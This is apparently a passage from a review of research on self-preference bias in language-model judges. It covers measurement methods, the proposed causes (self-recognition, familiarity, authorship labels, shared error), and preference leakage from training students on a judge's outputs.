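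On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers 10.9 extra points, GPT-5 gave its own 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its own 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-oss-120B scored their own answers slightly too low, by 0.2 and 1.1 points respectively.

Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate of the twelve judges on this benchmark, and six other judges also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points. Some of the 10.9-point bonus it gave itself therefore probably reflects a weakness that many judges share. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way, because only the two Claude models also clearly overrated its answers, by 1 and 2 points.

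GPT-5 scored 71 by majority vote and the runner-up scored 63, so the bonus would not have changed who came first. Lower in the ranking, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were only 2 points apart, and a bonus of this size would reverse their order. The vote may also make the bias look smaller than it is, because every judge's family had a vote. When the researchers left out the GPT family's vote, GPT-5's ratio of wrongly granted passes on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

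### Comparing judges with human raters

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people for the gold labels. Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarizing tasks, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. The researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

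judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. In one of the paper's invented cases, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

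GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, especially for faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from other models in their own families. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, which was about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

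The human raters often disagreed about small differences in quality, and their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. Such noisy scores cannot fully control for real quality, so the regression may count the remainder as self-preference. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other model families. This makes rater noise a less likely explanation, although judges from different families could share some preferences.

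### Judging image captions

Self-preference also appears when judges score image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected almost 1.3 million scores by having twelve models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, with and without human-written captions for reference.

They arranged the average scores in a table with a column for each judge and a row for each caption writer, and standardized it twice. First they subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which puts strict and lenient judges on the same scale. Then they did the same to each row, which removes differences in how good the writers are. The resulting scores measure how far each judge departs from the other judges' view of a writer, in standard deviations.

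All twelve models rated their own captions above average on this measure, both with and without reference captions. Without self-preference, about half should have fallen below average. With reference captions, GPT-4o scored 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.64 and InternVL2.5-8B, an open-weight model, 3.02. The highest possible score with twelve judges is about 3.3. The score measures how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is, not how many points the judge adds to their rating. If the other judges nearly agree about a model's captions, even a tiny bonus from that model gives it a high score.

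The scores also changed with the setup. When the researchers removed the reference captions, GPT-4o's score rose to 1.08 and Gemini's fell to 1.84. A single outlier can also distort the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest score, 0.49, but only because LLaVA-1.5 had rated its captions exceptionally low, which widened the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score was 0.93.

### Why do the results for Claude differ?

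Claude models appear in several of these studies, and their results differ in direction as well as size.

| Study | Judge | Task and format | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General requests, pairwise | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.229 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code, yes or no | Test results | Ratio 1.78 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Instructions, yes or no | Program | Ratio 0.98 |
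| Pombal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medical chats, yes or no | Vote of five judges | +1.5 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Medical questions, ranking | Seven other judges | +0.97 positions |
| Ansari and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Medical questions, scores from 0 to 5 | Seven other judges | +0.02 points |

The first four rows all concern Claude Sonnet 4.5. On code, it could go wrong by missing its own bug. In the test of equally good answers, it chose between answers such as two sound methods of cleaning a showerhead, where there may be no error to miss and the choice is a matter of taste. A model can be bad at finding its own bugs and still prefer other models' prose. The gold labels also differ. The code result relies on tests that either pass or fail, while the −0.229 relies on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly judging which answers are equally good.

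The two results for Claude Opus 5 come from the same answers, judged in the same calls. Ansari and colleagues asked each judge to score eight answers and then rank them. A ranking without ties can turn a slight preference into a whole position. The score measure subtracts the other judges' average score from the judge's own, without correcting for strictness. If Opus is a strict scorer, it could mark its own answer down less than the other answers and still have a difference near zero. Strictness doesn't affect the ranking, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

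A judge's settings can change the result. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 with default settings and between 1.55 and 1.63 when Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Its accuracy also rose from 84% to about 92%. Reasoning may have helped it catch other models' failures more than its own, which would raise the ratio even as the judge improved. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain.

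### Models released later in 2026

The largest of the later studies, the medical one by Ansari and colleagues, used eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. When the models held consultations with a simulated patient, the average was 0.53 to 0.62 positions. The study has no outside gold label, so a judge would also look biased if it correctly ranked its own answer higher than the other seven did.

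*K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from scientists, found that GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own work by 0.83 points relative to the other judges, after correcting for strictness. That is about twice the gap between first and second place on its leaderboard. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents a bonus of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale compared with a GPT-5.5 judge. With only two judges, some of this bonus could come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92).

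*PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives firmer evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family, because it compares judges with human labels and six unrelated judges. Claude Sonnet 4 favored answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 percentage points more than people and the unrelated judges did, and answers from Claude 3 Opus by 6.3 points more.

Other studies found little or no self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used a program to check whether models had called software tools correctly. GPT-5.4 overrated its own calls by 1.2 percentage points on average, which was within the range of its errors on four other models (−2.4 to +3.4). On one of four measures it overrated itself by 17 points, but the study could not determine whether self-preference was the cause. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged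 explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On one measure, scored from 0 to 1, each rated its own explanations 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. On another, Gemini rated GPT-5.4's explanations 0.10 higher than GPT-5.4 did.

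## Why would a judge favor its own text?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of self-preference. In the multiplication example, the judge might pick its own wrong answer, 398, because it recognizes the text as its own, because the wording is easy for it to predict, because the prompt names it as the author, or because it repeats the mistake when checking the answer.

| Proposed cause | What the judge responds to | What should weaken the preference |
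|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Signs that it wrote the answer | Disguising the author |
| Familiarity | Wording that it can easily predict | Comparing equally predictable answers |
| Authorship labels | A statement of who wrote the answer | Removing or swapping the label |
| Shared error | A mistake that it also makes when judging | Supplying the correct solution |

Several of these causes can act at once, and few experiments change only one of them.

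### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary the model had written and which it preferred. The score for each question was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. A score of 0.5 is chance.

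GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The two weaker models scored much closer to 0.5 on both measures. The researchers then fine-tuned them to recognize their own summaries, training on half of the articles and testing on the other half. The table shows GPT-3.5's results after training on XSUM.

| Training examples | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
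|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Self-preference rose along with self-recognition, although the training examples covered only authorship. With 500 examples, the effect also carried over to the other collection. This is the best-known evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference.

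Another possible explanation for the correlation is that training GPT-3.5 on the authorship question taught it to give the same answer to the preference question. The two prompts are nearly identical. Both show an article and two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2". The training did affect other tasks, since some of the fine-tuned models replied to a request for a summary with only the characters 1 and 2.

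The control runs fit this explanation too. The researchers trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. GPT-3.5 trained to compare vowels on CNN/DailyMail scored 0.18 for recognition and 0.17 for preference on that dataset. Panickssery and colleagues argue that the controls strengthen their case because these models fall on the same line as the ones trained for recognition. But the same line would appear if each model applied the rule it had learned to every question in that format.

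Results from before the fine-tuning avoid this problem. On single XSUM pairs, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary already correlated with its preference for that summary (a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the cause could run the other way, with the model claiming whichever summary it prefers. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to find their own answer chose the one they rated best, whoever had written it. Panickssery and colleagues described their results as initial evidence and had no gold labels for the quality of the summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to this task, they found no surplus self-preference.

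Researchers also disagree about how well models can recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no. When asked to pick the author from a list of the ten, they did about as well as chance. The models saw one text at a time in this test, and GPT-4 in the 2024 study also rarely claimed a summary that it saw alone, even its own. Recognition is easier with two texts side by side, because the model only has to pick the more likely of the two. If recognition contributes to self-preference, its effect should be largest in pairwise comparison, where Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference.

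### Familiarity

A judge could also favor its own text without recognizing it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a particular model to predict. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

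A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 5 if it gives every token a probability of 0.2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability.

Suppose three notes to the neighbor are equally good and each deserves 7 points. The judge wrote the first, which has a perplexity of 2. Another model wrote the second, which has a perplexity of 5, and a third model that writes like the judge wrote the last, which has a perplexity of 2. If the judge in effect deducts 0.2 points for each unit of perplexity, it gives its own note 6.6, the second 6.0 and the third 6.6. It then favors both its own note and the third model's note over the second by 0.6 points.

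Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this pattern in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human verdict. They first measured self-preference in eight judges and found the most in GPT-4. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the opponent's. People preferred the opponent's answer in 278 of 2,238 cases, and if many of those were close calls, the gap overstates the bias.

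The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six open models in the original set favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and their pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. This is evidence that these judges favored familiar text rather than recognizing their own, since a judge that responded to authorship should have treated its own answers differently from equally predictable answers by others.

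The evidence has a large gap because OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the most biased judge. Among the open models, oasst-pythia-12b favored predictable text but slightly underrated its own answers, which the familiarity theory doesn't explain. Wataoka and colleagues also measured perplexity without changing it, so the judges may be favoring some other feature that predictable answers share, such as a conventional layout. Newer Llama models also favored predictable text more than people did, but the researchers could not test them for self-preference because the data contained no human votes on those models' answers.

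Wataoka and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that GPT-4 may judge answers by how well they follow the policies it learned in training. It would then both write and reward answers of that kind, without having to recognize its own text or respond to perplexity itself. In one of their examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

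### Being told who wrote the answer

The ingredient-choosing study by Chae and colleagues tested authorship labels in a second experiment. For each of ten judges, they took 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

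The judge scored selections 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when they were labeled as its own. Each selection was the same under both labels, so quality, familiarity and shared error cannot explain the difference. The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points), but this is weak evidence about self-preference in blind judging, because the pairs were equal on the judge's own blind scores, which would already have included any such bias.

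Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled "own" by 0.28 points and barely changed its scores for those labeled "other", while GPT-5.5 lowered its "other" scores by 0.34 points and barely changed its "own" scores. In a second test, with 90 research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so the label doesn't make judges more generous on every criterion.

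Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation. Each model selected from a set of ready-made sentences, and its choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, against 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not favor their own selections in blind scoring. This is a weak test of the perplexity theory, because the sentences were not newly written and the judges saw them in shuffled order, so a model's own selection may not have been easier for it to predict.

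A model's response to a label may depend on whether it has been told which model it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match rival models' names to positive and negative words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly favored "GPT" over "Gemini". Through OpenAI's programming interface, which does not give the model its name, it favored "GPT" in 53% of its matches, about what chance would give. Adding a line that said it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, and a line that said it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name was not enough. This is strong evidence that a stated identity can cause a preference, although matching words is a very different task from grading answers.

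Experiments that label answers with model names have had mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues put correct or swapped names on the news summaries. Swapping the names cut GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, revealing which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. One possible reason for the mixed results is that a model may not recognize its commercial name as its own. Lehr and colleagues found that both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked which version of Claude they were, answered "Claude 2.0". The phrase "your own selection" avoids this problem.

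Author labels can't explain self-preference on leaderboards that hide which model wrote each answer. They matter more when a developer asks a model to review and improve its own draft, because the prompt often identifies the author.

### Shared error

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate shared error from a preference for the judge's own style. The models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions about them, and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers analyzed pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

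In one experiment, a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to identify the answer as their own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Mistral-Small, for example, correctly chose its opponent's answer in 33.5% of such cases, up from 26.8%. Lower quality is unlikely to explain the change, because thirty human raters saw no difference between the original and edited answers, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer.

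Mahbub and Feng credit the improvement to weaker self-recognition. But swapping in a synonym also makes the answer harder for the judge to predict, so the familiarity theory would explain the improvement too. Some of their results are hard to explain by recognition. Mistral-Small identified its own answer in only 8.3% of cases before the edit and 7.1% after it, yet before the edit it preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of the harmful cases. In a follow-up on code, the researchers restyled programs by Llama 3.3 70B without changing what the programs did. In comparisons with GPT-3.5, the judge's accuracy on its own failures rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. The sample was small, but familiarity or some other response to style would explain this result better than recognition does.

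Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen if style were the whole cause. Judges also identified their own answers more often. The answers now differed mainly in which option they defended, and the judges tended to choose the option they had picked before. The researchers call this "shared belief". It is the clearest sign of shared error in their study, although a judge that had misread the passage might also have weakened the correct argument while paraphrasing it.

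A third test set style against content by pairing the judge's own wrong choice with its opponent's reasoning, and the opponent's correct choice with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger models (DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models) became more likely to select the correct choice, while the two smaller ones (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) became less likely to. For the larger judges, their own style could therefore outweigh their earlier choice. The test can't show whether they recognized that style or merely found it familiar.

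Judges also share errors with other models, as the control by Roytburg and colleagues showed. They also measured a judge's uncertainty by how evenly it split its probability between the two answers. This split was similar whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or another model's (correlation 0.85), which suggests that the difficulty of the question matters more than who wrote the answer. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that code from all twelve models had failed. Five judges from different families agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they tended to wrongly pass the same failures.

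### Does perplexity matter in rubric grading?

Pombal and colleagues also tested familiarity and recognition directly, using nine open-weight judges. They divided the answers each judge had graded into four groups by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should have been close to 1 when the judge's own answers and the others were about equally predictable. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was 1.48 on the programming tests and 1.03 on the medical benchmark. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios.

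The programming result conflicts with Wataoka and colleagues' conclusion that perplexity is the essence of self-preference. The medical result provides little evidence either way, because the nine judges' ratios on that benchmark already averaged about 1 before any grouping. The judging tasks in the two studies also differed. A judge choosing between two chat answers may rate predictable wording as better, but whether a program passes a test depends on what the code does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) includes a related measure, the probability the judge assigns to each answer, in a study of family preference.

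The same nine judges also had to say whether they had written each answer. On the programming tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs they correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to identify. Pombal and colleagues take this as support for self-recognition. But a judge that sees no fault in a program may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it, in which case the shared error would lead to the apparent recognition.

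## Do judges favor models trained on their data?

A judge that favors familiar wording should favor any model that writes the way it does. The easiest way to make one model write like another is to train it on the other's answers, and developers who use synthetic data often do this. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the problem this can cause, where a judge overrates a student model because the judge or a closely related model wrote the student's training data. Most of the evidence comes from this one paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2026.

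The name echoes data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. In preference leakage, the student has learned to write in a style the judge favors, even if it never saw a test question. Preference leakage also differs from family preference, which *Who Judges Matters* measures in a fixed group of judges without considering the judged models' training data.

Li and colleagues define leakage by a comparison. It occurs when a judge related to the generator gives the student a higher average score than an unrelated judge of similar ability would. They distinguish three ways in which a judge and a generator can be related:

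- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers built it by fine-tuning the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and probably share much of their design and training data.

### The experiment

In the main experiment, three models both write the training data and judge the results. They are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment has three steps:

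1. Each of the three models answers the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions.
2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, which gives them a GPT-4o student, a Gemini student and a Llama student.
3. Two of these students answer the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and the two models that trained them each judge which student's answers are better.

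The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with Mistral 7B as the student and once with Qwen2.5-14B. They used the base version of each because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers.

### How the leakage score works

Each pair of students gets one leakage score. For each student, the researchers average the win rates it gets from the two judges, then calculate how far its own judge is above that average:

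excess = (win rate from its own judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against the Gemini student, while Gemini gives the GPT-4o student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, so the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The Gemini student gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so its excess is also 20%. The leakage score is therefore 20%, which is relative to the average win rate. If the two students are equally good, each judge has added 10 percentage points to its own student's win rate.

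The second half of this calculation adds no new information. When a judge can't declare a tie, every win for one student is a loss for the other, so both halves of the score rest on the same disagreement between the judges. If the first student gets a win rate of a from its own judge and b from the other judge, both written as fractions, the score simplifies to

leakage score = (a − b) / [(a + b) × (2 − a − b)]

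A case in the paper's appendix confirms this. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave it 36.8%. The two excesses are 19.9% and 16.9%, which average 18.4%. The simplified formula gives the same result, 0.183 / (0.919 × 1.081) = 0.184. Arena-Hard allows ties, so the two halves are less closely linked there, but both still come from the same comparisons.

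The score therefore can't show which judge is biased. If people would have given the GPT-4o student 37%, then Gemini was unbiased and GPT-4o added all 18 points. If people would have given it 55%, then Gemini was the biased judge. The leakage score is 18.4% in both cases. The score also misses any bias the judges share, because if both overrate the GPT-4o student by 10 points, the difference between them stays the same.

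The division also makes scores hard to compare across pairs. When two judges disagree by 20 points, the score is 20% if the win rates are 60% and 40%, but 31% if they are 90% and 70%.

To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues asked three people to compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. Compared with these votes, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less, and Llama least. This order is tentative because, with only 100 questions, chance can shift a win rate near 50% by about 10 points in either direction.

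### Large scores for some pairs, none for others

The table shows the leakage scores for the three pairs of judges.

| Student | Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
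| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama agreed almost perfectly about each other's students, for at least two possible reasons. Neither may have favored its own student, or the two may have similar preferences and write similar training data, so that both overrate both students by about the same amount. The score doesn't show which explanation is right.

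The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Mistral students, the average score was 10.4% for Claude and GPT-4o, 11.8% for Claude and Gemini, and −3.5% for Claude and Llama. If each judge had a fixed bias toward its students, a pair's score would be roughly the sum of the two biases, and the Mistral scores in the table would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. But Claude's bias would then have to be 7 points when paired with GPT-4o, −8 with Gemini and 0 with Llama. The Qwen students show much the same mismatch. Leakage therefore seems to depend on the combination of models, perhaps on how different their styles are.

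The large scores are not random noise. When Li and colleagues repeated the measurement three times, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students barely changed. In a test that resampled the prompts 10,000 times, the scores for both pairs that include Gemini were significantly above zero. The exact figures are less dependable. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. For Llama and Gemini with Mistral students, the score is 7.4% in the significance test but 13.1% in the main results, a larger gap than the variation between repeated runs would explain.

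Li and colleagues also report that smaller students show more leakage, but the trend is weak. Among Llama 3 students, the average leakage score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, the 3-billion version had the highest score (35.4%), and the 14-billion version scored slightly higher than the 7-billion one. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly surface features such as format. Two weak students may also make equally poor arguments, so that judges have little except style to compare.

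### Does a closer relationship mean more leakage?

The researchers next varied the relationship between judge and generator, then the training method. They used only Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini, or relatives of those two models.

| Setting | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training data | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge's student wrote the data, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
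| Judge's student wrote the data, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Close relative of the judge wrote the data | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| More distant relative wrote the data | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judge only picked the better answers (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers served as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

For the two inheritance rows, the researchers again trained one Mistral model on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini. Each of these Mistral models then wrote answers to train a new Mistral model, and GPT-4o and Gemini judged the new models. Almost all of the leakage remained after the extra step, even with new prompts. A developer could therefore train on data from a small open model, never use GPT-4o directly, and still gain from having GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers tested only generators that learned from the judge, although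 the definition also includes judges that learned from the generator.

In the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated the data, and other GPT and Gemini models judged. Leakage averaged 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage weakens as the relationship between judge and generator becomes more distant. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also the weakest judges. A judge that picks at random gives every student a win rate of about 50%, so two such judges would have a leakage score of about zero however closely related they were to the generators. The drop to 2.8% could therefore come from noisier verdicts, a more distant relationship, or both.

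### Writing the answers or choosing between them

In the DPO setting, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people, then had it write two answers to each prompt. The judge, GPT-4o or Gemini, picked the better one. The researchers then trained Mistral on those choices with DPO, so none of the training text came from the judge. The average leakage score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score for supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own answers.

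Li and colleagues suggest that learning from pairs makes a model less likely to memorize its training data. A simpler explanation is that the student never saw the judge's writing and could only learn which of its own answers the judge preferred. The result therefore does not show that DPO is safe in general. In many projects, the preferred answers come from a stronger model, so the student would learn from that model's text, as in supervised fine-tuning. The experiment also covers only one round of preference training, and repeated rounds with the same judge could have a larger effect.

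In the last setting, the student model's prompt included four of the judge's answers as examples, but the model received no training on the judge's data. The average score was slightly negative (−2.7%), so a few examples were not enough to produce leakage.

The researchers also tested how much of the training data has to come from the judge. They kept the total at 30,000 examples and drew 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the judge's answers, filling the rest with human writing or with answers by many other models. Leakage rose with the judge's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared. This is good evidence that the training data is responsible, because the judges and the test questions stayed the same. But as the judge's share falls, the two students' training sets and answers also become more alike, which would give any two judges less to disagree about.

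### What does the student pick up?

The judges could not tell which answers came from models trained on their data. When shown one answer and asked whether it came from such a model, GPT-4o was right in 41.0% of cases, Llama in 41.8% and Gemini in 53.2%, while guessing would give about 50%. When shown two answers, GPT-4o was right in 52.0% of cases, Gemini in 44.2% and Llama in only 29.8%. Llama's result is too far below 50% to be guessing, so it may have responded to a real difference between the answers but chosen the wrong one.

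Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to identify which of the three students had written each answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The generators had thus left traces in the answers that a simple classifier could find but the judges could not identify. This fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference better than the self-recognition one.

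To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording. They used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without distinctive style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
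| Without distinctive formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Without distinctive wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Rewriting the style or formatting removed nearly half of the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, but less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. Li and colleagues conclude that judges respond mainly to style and format, and that wording matters little. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the wording also removed about a third. Any rewrite by Qwen puts both answers partly into Qwen's style, which makes them more alike, so some of each reduction may not come from removing the targeted feature. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without targeting any feature would have helped separate the two effects.

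Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest for math questions, where a judge can check the result, and higher for writing and programming.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) indirectly supports the familiarity explanation. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers by people, by several models, or by Llama 3.1 alone, then measured how well the original Llama could predict the new models' text. For the 8-billion-parameter version, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on its own answers, 1.38 after training on answers by several small models, and 2.68 after training on human answers. A model trained on Llama's text thus stays easy for Llama to predict. Fine-tuning generally reduced self-preference, least when all the data came from one model and most when people had written it. Because the fine-tuned models were all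 Llama models, the study can't show how familiar an unrelated model's text would become to Llama.

Shared training data can also make two judges' preferences more similar. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. In comparisons with each other, the fine-tuned models overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The official chat versions, which Meta and Alibaba trained on different data, overrated theirs by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Models from different developers may therefore not be independent judges if they learned from the same text.

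### Evidence from leaderboards and human votes

Leakage is possible on public leaderboards. Li and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 models as judges while listing models trained on the output of OpenAI models. To estimate the effect, they compared the ranks of 41 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Three versions of Vicuna, a chat model trained on OpenAI models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. The judge itself ranked one place higher. The researchers take this as a sign that leakage affects real leaderboards more than self-preference does.

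There are too few data to support that conclusion. An average of 1.33 places across three models is a total of four places, and the self-preference figure is based on one model moving one place. The two leaderboards use different questions and different kinds of voters, so these shifts mean little without knowing how far the other 37 models moved. The judge is also newer than the Vicuna models, so it can't have written their training data. At most, it belongs to the same family as the model that did, and that kind of relationship had the weakest effect in the paper's experiments.

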